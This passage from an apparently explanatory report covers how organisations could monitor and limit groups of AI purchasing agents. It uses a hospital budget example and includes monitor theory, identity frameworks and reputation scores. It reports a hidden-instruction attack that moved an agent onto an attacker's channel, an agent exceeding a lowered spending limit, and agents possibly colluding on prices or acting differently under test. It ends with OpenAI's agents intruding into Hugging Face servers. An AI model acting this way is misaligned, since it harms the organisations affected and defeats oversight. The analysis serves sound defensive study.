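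Organisations may be able to monitor the whole group without pooling everyone's data. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns rather than customer records. The hospitals' data protection group could similarly share only the types of message that had led to leaks.

Some monitoring has to be compulsory because the member that would do it profits from the harm. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no way to communicate with one another. A station that noticed the effect would have had little reason to report it. Shared records could even make the problem worse, since rival suppliers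 could match prices more easily if they could see them. A monitor outside the competing firms should therefore hold the price data, and each firm should see only its own.

### From admission to a disputed order

Suppose the hospitals and the supplier have signed such an agreement, and the German hospital wants to bring in a new purchasing agent.

1. **Admission.** The hospital submits the vendor's test results, and an identity provider that all four organisations accept links the agent to the hospital. The agent then joins a joint test. If it passes and no member objects within a week, the group adds it to the list of agents that may order.
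2. **Vocabulary.** The agent's developer adapts it to the group's definitions. An "amount" is everything the hospital will have to pay. A "commitment" is an order that the supplier has accepted and nobody has cancelled.
3. **Request.** The register shows commitments of $31,000 from Australia and $26,000 from Singapore, which leaves $8,000 of the reserve. The German agent orders 2,000 boxes of gloves for $30,000. That takes $5,000 from the reserve and brings the total to $87,000. The Australian hospital agrees.
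4. **Confirmation.** Both agents send back the quantity, amount and delivery date in a fixed form. The forms match, and the German agent checks again that it still has authority to spend $30,000.
5. **Clearance.** The register counts the $30,000 immediately, so nobody else can spend it, but the supplier waits 24 hours before shipping.

The second check of authority in step 4 guards against out-of-date permissions. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its agent's spending limit during a negotiation, but the agent closes a deal above the new limit because it checked its authority only at the start.

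During the clearance period, the supplier issues a draft invoice for $35,000. Its agent had treated "amount" as the price of the goods and recorded $5,000 for express freight elsewhere. The confirmation forms did not show this, because both had 30,000 in the "amount" field. A common format cannot stop two organisations from giving one field different meanings. With freight, the joint total would be $92,000, above limit A.

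A finance officer at the German hospital notices the invoice and objects, which freezes the order. An investigator joins the two log segments and finds that the German agent recorded $30,000 as the full cost, while the supplier's agent recorded the same $30,000 and a separate freight charge. The arbitrator named in the agreement applies the agreed definition, so the supplier can either deliver for $30,000 or release the hospital from the order. The supplier receives a warning because this is its first violation. The group adds a freight field to the form, repeats the joint test and sends all members a short report.

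Without the clearance period, the gloves might have shipped before anyone saw the invoice, and the German hospital could not have reversed the deal alone. But the period delays every order by a day, so the hospitals would need an exception for urgent supplies, with a person approving the order and the register still counting it.

A clearance period cannot undo a leak, so placeholders are more useful for limit B. The Singapore agent would work with a code in place of a patient's surgery date, and separate software would insert the real date only into messages to recipients who are allowed to have it. The German agent would never hold the date, so it could not copy the date into an order. The hospitals would still have to agree beforehand who contacts the supplier and the patients if a leak still occurs.

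### When no agreement exists

These rules cover only the channels that members have agreed to use. A counterparty might send an agent a link to another service or suggest moving to a different messaging system. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, used hidden instructions to make an OpenClaw agent create a new chat connection and accept messages through it from a bot they controlled. An agent that leaves the agreed channels is in an open environment, even if its owner has signed an agreement. Many other agents start in an open environment because their owners never had an agreement with the other side.

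Reid and colleagues describe two ways for an organisation to operate there, with nearly opposite designs. One is to restrict the agent tightly. Its owner gives it few tools, a narrow goal and a standard procedure to follow, and limits its answers to approved documents. Before release, testers play a hostile customer, and also take the model's place and try to break out of its restrictions. Reid and colleagues consider this approach well suited to simple tasks like that of Buddy, an agent that helps customers of the Australian hardware chain Bunnings choose products.

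A locked-down agent is safer because its owner doesn't need to know who it is dealing with. If the hospitals' supplier opened such an agent to the public, it might take catalogue orders at list price and do nothing else. A malicious buyer could waste its time but could not talk it into a discount. The supplier would give up most of what makes an agent useful, such as negotiating, proposing substitutes or working with an unfamiliar partner. The design also wouldn't enforce limit A, because the agent would treat the three hospitals as unrelated customers.

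The other way is to let the agent do more and join voluntary shared infrastructure. The agent must be able to connect to services that support a common standard, find other agents that use it, and verify that they do. This lets it deal with unfamiliar agents whose owners it can identify.

Joining reduces an organisation's independence because it must rely on registries and identity services that it does not run and that an attacker might take over. Joining also exposes a more powerful agent to more people. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, the agents assigned to deceive the others won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. In another experiment, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate among several agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. A valid identity would not have prevented either result,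 so Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted, even on infrastructure that an organisation has chosen to rely on.

Much of the infrastructure is also missing. Standards for digital identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues these identities to agents. The closest model is Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates browsers use to identify websites. It became nearly universal, but no organisation has both the standing and the funding to provide a similar service for agents.

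A company could combine the two designs by using a narrow agent with strangers and a more capable one with members of its own groups. It could also raise the stakes gradually, for example by allowing prepaid orders of up to $500 with any identified supplier and larger ones only under a contract.

### The Know-Your-Agent project

Payments are further along than most areas. Mastercard's Agent Pay came to Australia in January 2026 and lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac customers authorise an agent to buy things with their cards. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can tell that an agent made the purchase. But an agent that shops across several payment networks may have to meet each network's requirements separately.

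On 10 September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, announced a joint framework to reduce this duplication. The name, Know-Your-Agent, echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out on people. Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) list three areas of work:

- **Traceability.** Each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
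- **Certification.** Each agent has to meet shared requirements for security and behaviour.
- **Monitoring.** The networks keep assessing each agent, using identity and transaction data.

Each network keeps its own process for verifying agents and deciding on transactions. According to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up* (2026), the aim is for card networks and digital wallets to recognise trusted agents while keeping their own risk controls. Visa could therefore accept that an agent belongs to the German hospital and still refuse its payment.

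It is less clear how far the networks will recognise one another's registrations. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that Jiang-Ming Yang, Ant International's chief innovation officer, said an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard. In the more cautious joint announcement, the companies say they will "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". Each already has its own protocol for agent payments. The two statements are compatible if Visa would treat Ant's registration as evidence and then run its own checks. But a firm that planned on a single registration would be relying on Yang's remark.

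There are no results to judge the project by. The announcement gives no figures for enrolled agents, fraud or mistaken refusals. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, notes that the framework came with no specifications, governance or timeline.

The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, an industry platform convened by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. They are building on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework that MAS proposed in July. It covers what an agent may do, how to assess an action before it takes effect, and which records to keep. The framework is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

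MAS has since taken a more active part. On 19 November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, said it would facilitate a Know Your Agent protocol for financial institutions, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. The protocol would let a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding what the agent may do. MAS will also set up a sandbox in which agents can manage companies' cash and make payments. The company that owns the agent will set its mandate, and each bank will decide the terms on which it accepts the agent's instructions. Chia said many institutions have no terms or channels for agents yet. He advised against giving agents login details, as some customers do.

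In both projects, the members agree on how to recognise an agent and each keeps control of its own risks, as the fourth view recommends. Together, the projects could let the hospitals' supplier reliably identify who operates a purchasing agent. They would not enforce limit A, which concerns three agents together. If the German hospital paid through Visa and the Singapore hospital through a digital wallet, neither network would have a record of both payments unless the networks also agreed to combine their records.

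### Competing standards

Visa, Mastercard and Ant began with three protocols for roughly the same purpose, and overlapping standards are appearing elsewhere too, including China's standards for connecting agents. If vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different standards for agents, or implement one standard differently, their customers may be unable to share infrastructure. Reid and colleagues add that no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making the vendors' identity systems work together.

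Translation between standards can help, but the number of translators grows quickly if every pair of standards needs its own. In that case, n standards need n(n − 1)/2 translators, so ten standards would need 45. If each standard instead translates to and from one common format, it needs only one adapter, so ten standards would need ten adapters.

Translation can also lose information. Suppose one network's credential includes a spending cap and another's has no field for it. The translator can drop the cap, which is dangerous, or reject the agent, which stops it from working across the two networks. Rejecting the agent is the better default for a hospital.

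A small group can avoid most of this by naming one order format in its agreement and asking each vendor to support it. The extra work then falls on organisations that belong to many groups. A supplier with 40 hospital groups as customers could have to handle 40 formats, and might well accept only the one its largest customers use.

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that variety lets groups try different rules and copy the ones that work. That is a good argument for letting groups choose their own quotas and sanctions, but a weaker one for letting them choose their own identity schemes, because each new scheme makes it harder to recognise agents from outside. Reid and colleagues expect shared infrastructure to be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on incompatible systems. Groups would therefore do best to agree on a few common identity fields early and leave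 the rest open.

### Incidents that members keep to themselves

Shared incident reports are useful only if members file them. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database mainly record harms that are already public. Companies find many subtler failures internally, and Reid and colleagues consider these the most useful for governance. But companies have a reason to keep quiet about them to protect their reputation. That reason may be even stronger within a group, where the readers of a report include the member's own customers.

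A duty to report helps only if somebody can find out about the incidents that members leave out. The group can use the joined logs to estimate how many are missing. Suppose members report eight incidents in a year, and an auditor who has not seen the reports searches the logs and finds ten, including four of those eight. The members therefore reported 40% of the incidents the auditor found. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 20 in total. The reports and the auditor's search together cover 14, so about six are missing from both.

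This method, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent. The estimate will be too low if the incidents that are easiest to report are also the easiest to find in the logs, which seems likely. Even so, an estimate of 20 would show the group that its eight reports were far from complete.

The group can also make members more willing to report their own mistakes. It could exempt promptly reported mistakes from sanctions, remove the member's name before circulating the report, and penalise only incidents that it first discovers in the logs. This would not work for a member that profits from the incident, such as a supplier whose agent has found a way to keep prices high. The group needs its own monitoring for those cases.

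### Reputation scores

Without a shared contract, a company might rely on a reputation score that combines other parties' experiences with an agent. Ant International already has a proprietary Agent Trust Rating, which determines whether an agent is trustworthy and how much autonomy it gets. A score is useful to a hospital that has never dealt with a supplier, but the supplier has an incentive to raise it.

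The simplest way to inflate an agent's reputation is to register other agents to rate it favourably, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose an agent has ten genuine ratings, four of them favourable, for a score of 40%. If its owner registers 90 more agents and each gives it a favourable rating, the score rises to 94%. If the rating system's operator could tell that all 90 belonged to the same owner, it could discard their ratings and return the score to 40%. Reliable reputation scores therefore depend on the identity checks that the payment networks are trying to share.

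On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or nearly 90 agents each on average. One person can have honest reasons to run many agents, so the ratio doesn't prove manipulation. But a score that counted each agent as an independent witness would be almost meaningless there.

Identity checks do not stop an agent from earning a good score and then abusing it. A supplier's agent could fill 50 small orders perfectly and then take payment for a $35,000 order that it never delivers. To limit this, a hospital could consider the value of an agent's past orders as well as their number, so that a record of $100 sales would not qualify the agent for a $35,000 order.

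Reputation scores can also be biased without any attack, because language models give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise what agents report about one another. To correct this, a platform would have to reward negative reports and let outsiders audit the scores. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system that both resisted invented identities and corrected for this bias. A proprietary rating is particularly hard to check, because only its owner knows how the evidence is weighted.

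## Can local checks keep a limit on the whole system?

The four views put their checks in different places and disagree about whether checks that each cover part of the activity can enforce a limit on all of it. Some of that disagreement can be settled by proof. Computer scientists and control engineers proved the main results decades before companies used language models as agents. The proofs are about what a checker can observe and block, so they apply however the agent works internally.

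### What a single monitor can enforce

The simplest checker watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, and so would a gateway that refuses orders. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. A rule has to meet three conditions:

1. It gives a verdict on each run of the program separately, without reference to what happens in other runs.
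2. No later step repairs a violation. If a run has broken the rule, every continuation of that run has broken it too.
3. Every violation happens at some definite step, so the monitor doesn't have to wait forever to find it.

In symbols, let p(σ) mean that the run σ obeys the rule, and let σ[..i] be the first i steps of σ. The first condition is that a system satisfies the rule exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ it can produce. The second is that if p(τ) is false for a partial run τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. The third is that if p(σ) is false, then p(σ[..i]) is already false for some i.

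Computer scientists call a rule that meets all three conditions a safety property, which is a narrower meaning of "safety" than the usual one. Limit A is a safety property because an order that takes the joint commitments to $95,000 breaks it immediately, and later cancellations can't undo the breach. One monitor that received every order could enforce limit A by storing a single number.

A rule that the supplier must eventually deliver what a hospital has paid for is not a safety property. However long the hospital has waited, the supplier might still deliver tomorrow, so the monitor can never report a violation. A 14-day deadline would let the monitor detect a late delivery but not prevent one, because halting the supplier's agent doesn't stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar time limit to show that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For late deliveries, the hospitals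 would need refunds or penalties instead.

The monitor also has to receive every relevant step, be able to stop the program, and be protected from tampering by the program. The first requirement is easy to get wrong. A program can evade a rule against sending messages if the monitor misses any way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system.

The result has two consequences for groups of agents. First, a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but it blocks some runs that the looser rule allows. In the extreme case, a monitor that blocks everything satisfies any safety property. Second, several monitors working side by side enforce only the combination of their separate rules, so they enforce a limit on the total only if those rules together imply it.

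### When several checkers can replace one

No hospital's checker receives all the orders. Rudie and Wonham (1992), in *Think globally, act locally*, studied this kind of arrangement, in which separate local controllers have to enforce a limit on a whole system. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for a solution to exist.

*Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) expresses the condition in terms of knowledge. A local controller, called a supervisor, "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every situation consistent with what the supervisor has observed. Whenever an action would break the rule, at least one supervisor that can block the action must know that the rule forbids it.

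More formally, let t be the sequence of events so far, and let Pᵢ(t) be what remains of t after removing the events that supervisor i cannot observe. If an action σ is possible after t but forbidden, there must be a supervisor i that can block σ and for which the following holds:

for every sequence t′ with Pᵢ(t′) = Pᵢ(t), the rule does not permit σ after t′.

Control engineers call this condition co-observability. Suppose Australia and Singapore have each committed $35,000 and the German agent is about to order another $35,000. The German checker could block the order, but it has observed only its own hospital's activity, so it cannot determine whether the other two have spent $70,000 this month or nothing. If they had spent nothing, the order would be fine. The other two checkers cannot block a German order. The condition fails, so the three checkers cannot enforce limit A exactly, whatever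 software they run.

The condition holds if the supplier's order system also acts as a checker, because it receives all three orders and can refuse any of them. However, the theorem assumes that every supervisor follows its rule, and the supplier has a commercial reason not to. The arrangement also fails if the hospitals start using a second supplier, because then neither supplier receives every order.

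The theorem also requires what engineers call controllability, meaning that an event nobody can block must never turn a permitted situation into a forbidden one. For example, a nurse might telephone the supplier in an emergency. If the agents have already committed $85,000, her $10,000 order breaks limit A, and no checker can block it. The agents therefore have to leave room for telephone orders, as they would with the $10,000 reserve for outages.

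Whether local checks can keep a limit depends heavily on what the supervisors do when none of them knows whether an action is legal. Ricker and Rudie first tried requiring that, for every possible action, some supervisor should know whether it was legal. This was too strict, because their supervisors allow an action unless one of them knows that it is illegal. Hospitals could reverse that default, so that a checker refuses any order it cannot prove acceptable. Limit A would then hold, but the German checker could never prove that a large order was acceptable, so it would refuse one even in a month when nobody else had bought anything.

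The other remedy is for the three checkers to communicate, since together they have enough information to stop the German order, though none has enough alone. *A bridge between decentralized and coordination control* confirms that some problems of this type cannot be solved unless the local supervisors exchange information about what they observe.

Without communication, the hospitals could settle for local rules that keep them within the limit but don't let them use all of it. A lecture handout by Schmidt, an engineer at Çankaya University, cites a 2004 proof by Tripakis that when co-observability fails, finding local supervisors that keep a system within its limit is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. Some cases can still be easy, including a budget.

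### Ways to hold a $90,000 budget

With fixed allowances, each hospital's checker compares its own agent's spending with a set figure. If every hospital gets $50,000, every order can pass its local check while the joint total reaches $150,000. Allowances of $30,000 are safe but, like the $30,000 caps in the first view, would block a $50,000 order from Singapore even when none of the budget has been spent.

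A division is safe if the allowances add up to no more than $90,000, but no safe division is best. An even split permits a $30,000 order from each hospital and refuses Singapore's $50,000 order. Allowances of $20,000, $20,000 and $50,000 permit Singapore's order but refuse a $30,000 order from either of the other two. The hospitals therefore have to choose whose orders to favour before they know who will need the money. More generally, Ricker and Rudie point out that when a rule is not co-observable, there may be no single least restrictive version of it that local supervisors can enforce.

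They could also take a risk with allowances of $45,000, which break the limit only if all three hospitals spend heavily in the same month. If each did so independently in one month out of ten, and spent nothing otherwise, they would overspend in one month out of 1,000. But hospitals run short of gloves for the same reasons at the same time, and agents built on one model may react to a shortage warning in the same way, so the real chance could be close to one in ten.

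A central counter, like the register in the second view, avoids the choice and accepts Singapore's $50,000 order whenever there is room under the limit. But the counter has to be working, and every order has to reach it before taking effect.

*The Escrow Transactional Method* (O'Neil, 1986) improved on the simple counter for databases in which many slow transactions draw on the same quantity. Such databases usually locked the record until the first transaction finished. In O'Neil's method, each transaction reserves an amount, and the database tracks the lowest and highest values the quantity could take, depending on which reservations go through. It accepts a new reservation only if the quantity would stay within its limits even in the worst case.

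This is useful to the hospitals because orders can fall through during the clearance period. In the following sequence, the register records how much of the $90,000 could be left:

| Event | Lowest possible remainder | Highest possible remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the month | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Australia reserves $35,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Germany reserves $30,000 | $25,000 | $90,000 |
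| Singapore asks for $40,000 and the register refuses | $25,000 | $90,000 |
| Australia's order falls through | $60,000 | $90,000 |
| Singapore asks again and the register accepts | $20,000 | $90,000 |
| Germany's order becomes final | $20,000 | $60,000 |

Singapore's first request fails because the remainder could have fallen to minus $15,000 if every order had gone through. Nobody has to wait for anyone else's order to become final, and the limit holds whatever the sequence in which reservations succeed or fail. But all the reservations are still made against one shared record, so this method improves the central counter without removing the need for one.

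*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* describes a later design that builds on the escrow idea but has no central record or authority. Copies of the database in different places communicate only in pairs, and a late message does not endanger the limit. SyncFree's *Bounded Counters* describes a data type of this kind, in which each copy holds permissions to change the number and a copy that runs short requests a transfer from another.

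For the hospitals, permissions would be transferable allowances. Each hospital starts with $30,000. When Singapore needs $50,000, Australia and Germany each send it $10,000 of their allowance, which leaves them with $20,000 each. Let sᵢ be what hospital i has committed, aᵢ its remaining allowance, and m the amount in transit between hospitals. Then:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + m = $90,000

An order moves money from a hospital's a to its s. Sending an allowance moves money from the sender's a to m, and receiving it moves money from m to the recipient's a. Each step leaves the sum unchanged, and since none of the amounts can be negative, the three commitments together never exceed $90,000.

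The sender has to reduce its own allowance before it sends the message. If the message gets lost, $10,000 goes unused, which is inconvenient but doesn't break the limit. If the sender takes the money back and the message then arrives late, two hospitals hold the same $10,000.

The joint limit also depends on each holder using its allowance only once. Suppose Germany commits its full $30,000 and also sends the same $30,000 to Singapore. Singapore now has an allowance of $60,000, Australia still has $30,000, and the joint total can reach $120,000. This can happen without fraud. German staff might restore their system from yesterday's backup, which still shows an allowance that the agent spent this morning. Or the hospital might run two copies of its agent, each drawing on the same allowance. SyncFree makes the programmer responsible for ensuring that each holder's operations run one after another.

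SyncFree also leaves the programmer to decide when one holder gives permissions to another. Among copies of one company's database, this decision is a matter of performance, but the hospitals would have to bargain over it, since a hospital that gives away its allowance in the first week may need it in the fourth. If they all keep their allowances, the result is the same as with fixed allowances of $30,000.

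| Arrangement | Highest possible total | Singapore's $50,000 order when nobody has spent anything | Who has to be honest | Effect of an outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 each | $150,000 | Accepted | Every hospital, though honesty doesn't protect the limit | Other hospitals carry on |
| $30,000 each | $90,000 | Refused | Every hospital | Other hospitals carry on |
| Central counter, with or without reservations | $90,000 | Accepted | Whoever runs the counter and whoever reports the orders | All ordering stops while the counter is down |
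| Transferable allowances | $90,000 | Accepted after two transfers | Every hospital, in its orders and its transfers | Hospitals can spend what they hold but cannot get more from one that is offline |

In the second arrangement, the supplier can help enforce the limit, because it can refuse any order above the buyer's $30,000 without adding up the others. With two suppliers, the hospitals would need six allowances of $15,000, one for each hospital at each supplier, and a $20,000 order to one supplier would fail. Dividing the budget further makes the allowances safer to check but less useful.

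Allowances also depend on the supply staying the same. Suppose the hospitals draw gloves from a common warehouse that receives 6,000 boxes a month, and each may take 2,000. If deliveries fall to 4,500 and nobody revises the allowances, the hospitals take 1,500 boxes more than arrive each month. A reserve of 3,000 boxes is then gone in two months, even though every hospital has kept to its allowance. Preventing this requires a shared measurement of the stock as well as allowances. The language models that exhausted a simulated fishery had a different problem because they had no quotas.

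### Why patient data does not divide into allowances

Limit B fails Schneider's first condition because whether a message reveals something depends on what the sender would have written in other circumstances. Suppose the German agent asks for an implant to arrive in week 32. If the hospital always schedules delivery for the week before surgery, the supplier can work out that the operation is in week 33. If the hospital has all its implants delivered in week 32, regardless of when the operations are, the same request reveals nothing about the date. A monitor that reads only the order cannot tell these cases apart. Schneider concludes that no monitor of the kind he describes can exactly enforce a rule that information must not flow from one place to another.

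A monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the flow. Schneider's example is a program that may not send messages once it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program if the program then tries to send a message. If the hospital applied this rule to patient files and messages to the supplier, an agent that had read a patient file could no longer order supplies. That is one reason to split the purchasing agent into separate records and ordering agents, as in the third view.

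The rule fails when data crosses from one company to another, even if each monitor applies it correctly. When the Singapore agent gives the German agent a surgery date for a joint order, the German agent has never opened a patient file, so its monitor stays in the first state and lets it send the date to the supplier.

In the terms of the local-supervisor theorem, the German checker can block the final message but has no information about where the date came from. The Singapore checker has that information but cannot block a German message. It could have blocked the earlier message to Germany, but the rules allowed that one.

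Provenance closes this gap by attaching the missing information to the data. In its crudest form, every message an agent sends after reading a patient file carries a mark. An agent that receives a marked message also enters the "file read" state, and everything it sends afterwards carries the mark. The German monitor would then stop the order.

However, the mark spreads. Once the German agent receives a marked message, its messages to Australia are marked too, and soon none of the three agents can buy gloves. The hospitals could instead mark individual values, restricting the surgery date but not the quantity. But a language model rewrites what it receives, so "surgery on 14 August" might become "needed by mid-August", and software that looks for the original value may not recognise the new wording. OpenAgentFlow's session memory also failed to recognise disguised values, and Chen and colleagues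 acknowledge that its provenance is only as complete as the set of points where the system observes data.

The hospitals could combine the two methods by marking everything an agent writes and removing the mark only when the output passes through a fixed form. The three-field order form from the third view would work if it offered only delivery months for implants, because a delivery week could reveal a surgery date.

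Provenance also requires one hospital to rely on another's marks, though it doesn't need to rely on all of them equally. If the Singapore hospital wrongly marks a message as patient data, the German hospital loses an order, but wrongly certifying a message as free of patient data may let a diagnosis reach the supplier. The German checker could therefore accept any mark that adds a restriction and demand independent evidence before accepting one that removes a restriction. A hospital that marked everything could stop its partners' purchasing, so the group would need a way to challenge marks.

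Even with perfect marks, a recipient could combine separate details to identify someone. If the supplier is trying to identify one patient out of 1,200, a ward narrows the search to 40 people, a surgery date to five, and a diagnosis to one. None of the three details identifies anyone alone, and they could arrive in three messages from two hospitals.

Unlike a spending limit, a disclosure limit would not work as a separate allowance for each hospital, because the effect of a detail depends on what the supplier already knows. The same diagnosis is harmless in the first message but identifies the patient in the third. To judge the third message, a checker needs a record of the first two, including any from other hospitals. It would also need to know what the supplier has learned elsewhere, for example from a delivery driver or a newspaper report about the operation, and no hospital has that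 information. The group can record only what its own members disclose, so it should set the limit well below the point at which those disclosures alone would identify someone.

### Prices that no single seller fixes

The hospitals might add a third limit, that suppliers' agents do not coordinate to keep prices high. Such coordination may not involve any forbidden action to block.

Suppose two suppliers sell gloves that cost them $10 a box. The hospitals buy 1,000 boxes a week from whichever supplier is cheaper and split the order equally if prices are the same. Each supplier's agent charges $20, so each supplier earns $5,000 a week. If one agent cut its price to $19, its supplier would sell all 1,000 boxes and earn $9,000 that week. But if the other agent always matches the lowest price it finds, both would charge $19 from the second week, and each supplier would earn $4,500 a week.

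Cutting the price gains the supplier $4,000 once but loses it $500 in every later week, so the gain is gone after eight more weeks. An agent that learns from its results and gives enough weight to later profits has reason to stay at $20. The two exchange no messages, and matching a competitor's price is normal in a competitive market.

The arrangement is stronger when the second agent responds faster. If it matched prices once a month instead of once a week, the supplier would gain $16,000 from the cut before the response and lose it over the next 32 weeks. If it matched within the hour, the supplier would gain about $24 and lose it within eight hours. Undercutting is therefore less worthwhile when software reprices constantly than it was when shopkeepers changed price labels by hand.

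A monitor on one supplier's agent would see a lawful price. A monitor that saw every price would see two suppliers charging $20 for a year, which could also happen under competition if gloves cost $19.50 to supply. Coordination differs from competition in how each agent would have responded if the other had cut its price. In a stable arrangement neither agent cuts its price, so the record doesn't show that response. This resembles limit B, because the answer depends on runs that didn't take place.

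Investigators can make up for this by comparing many markets, as Assad and colleagues did with German petrol stations. They found a 36% rise in margins, which would take a station from earning 10 cents a litre to 13.6 cents. Neither a driver nor a check on a single price would identify the extra 3.6 cents as a violation.

The evidence on language models is weaker. The market simulations that Bisconti and colleagues cite support the claim that high prices can arise without an instruction to collude, but they leave out the new entrants, bargaining buyers and changing costs that make high prices hard to maintain. Neither the simulations nor the petrol study establishes how often agents like the hospitals' suppliers would coordinate.

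An assessor with copies of both suppliers' agents could also create the missing runs by placing each agent in a test market, cutting the rival's price and recording the response. Schneider excluded this kind of evidence from his analysis, which covers only monitors that watch a single run, and he left open how much more a checker could enforce with information about alternative runs. The method has a weakness when used on agents, which may behave differently when they recognise a test.

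Another local rule would make matching harder by forbidding agents from reading competitors' prices. Stricter rules usually block some useful behavior too, and this one may reduce competition, because an agent that cannot read a rival's price cannot deliberately undercut it. The rule also wouldn't hide every price change, because an agent whose sales drop from 500 boxes to none in a week can infer that its rival has cut the price.

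### When safe parts make a safe whole

The budget example shows when the local contracts that Hyland and colleagues describe make the whole system safe. Schneider's result shows that three monitors with $30,000 caps enforce all three caps together. Total spending is then at most $90,000, so limit A holds. Monitors with $50,000 caps work just as well, but those caps together don't guarantee limit A. The proof therefore has to check each monitor and also show that the combined caps imply the joint limit.

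Delegation has a similar result with a similar gap. Along any single chain in SentinelAgent, each grant lies within the one before it, so the last grant lies within the first. But if the purchasing agent passes its $35,000 authority to three ordering agents, each chain is valid and the three can together spend $105,000. Checking each grant against the one before it protects against an agent exceeding its own mandate, but it doesn't count how many agents share that mandate.

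Hyland and colleagues want theorems that state when local guarantees still hold after routing, delegation, aggregation and execution. They list this among the open problems and describe modular design without such theorems as "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". The older results do not provide such theorems for language models, because they assume components that always follow their rules.

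A model follows its rules only most of the time, and the failures accumulate. Suppose a purchase passes through 20 components and each keeps its contract 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, at least one component fails in about 18% of purchases (1 − 0.99²⁰). Otherwise, the share could be lower or slightly higher, but it cannot exceed 20%, the sum of the separate failure rates. This accumulation is a reason to enforce spending limits with ordinary programs, which don't add a 1% failure rate at each step.

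Bisconti and colleagues go further than Hyland and colleagues, hypothesising that even perfect local alignment cannot prevent collective failure when feedback, network structure and shared incentives dominate. That is too strong as a claim about every limit, since $30,000 caps do prevent an overspend, but it is more plausible for behaviour that nobody has described in advance. Bisconti and colleagues expect the danger to depend on how densely the agents are connected, how much of their reasoning outsiders can reconstruct, and how far their goals drift apart.

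The measures Bisconti and colleagues propose all require data from many agents. One is the time an error takes to reach half of the agents in a network. Another is the share of agents that have adopted a risky behaviour. A third is the statistical link between messages that ought to be unrelated, which might indicate a hidden code. They had not yet tested the framework, so nobody can say what level of any measure should cause alarm.

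### Sorting the hospitals' limits

Where a check has to sit depends on what a checker needs in order to recognise a violation.

| What the checker needs | Examples | Arrangement that can hold the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's own actions | No order above $35,000, no order from an unapproved supplier, no payment without a signature | A monitor on each agent |
| A record that several parties contribute to | The $90,000 total, patient data that passes through another hospital, an allowance from a changing stock | A shared counter, transferable allowances or provenance marks |
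| Patterns across many agents, or how agents would respond in other circumstances | Coordinated prices, circular sales, an error that spreads through a network | An investigator with data from all parties, and tests on copies of the agents |

A circuit breaker can belong in any row, depending on whether the number that trips it comes from one agent, a shared record or the whole market.

The rows describe limits that the hospitals want to enforce exactly. They can often move a limit up the table by accepting a stricter rule. Caps of $30,000 turn the joint total into three local checks, but they also block some good orders. A fixed order form does much the same for patient data, if the hospitals can do without free text.

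Coordinated prices are the hardest to move, but the hospitals can limit the damage without proving coordination. Each could forbid its agent to pay more than $16 a box. A short program can enforce that rule whatever the suppliers' agents do, because it covers only one agent's own actions. Someone still has to work out that $16 is a fair price, which requires figures from a market where the suppliers really compete.

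## Who can see and stop an action that crosses company lines?

Every arrangement for keeping a joint limit depends on someone receiving the right records and being able to act on them in time. Two intrusions by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 suggest that companies are far from achieving this. In both cases OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, and they got into another organisation's system. Tracing an action would be harder in the hospitals' purchasing because it involves four developers.

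### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

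Hugging Face, which uses language models to sort through its security records, was the first to notice the intrusion, from a combination of signals. It removed the intruders, replaced the affected credentials, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not know which model powered it or who was running it.

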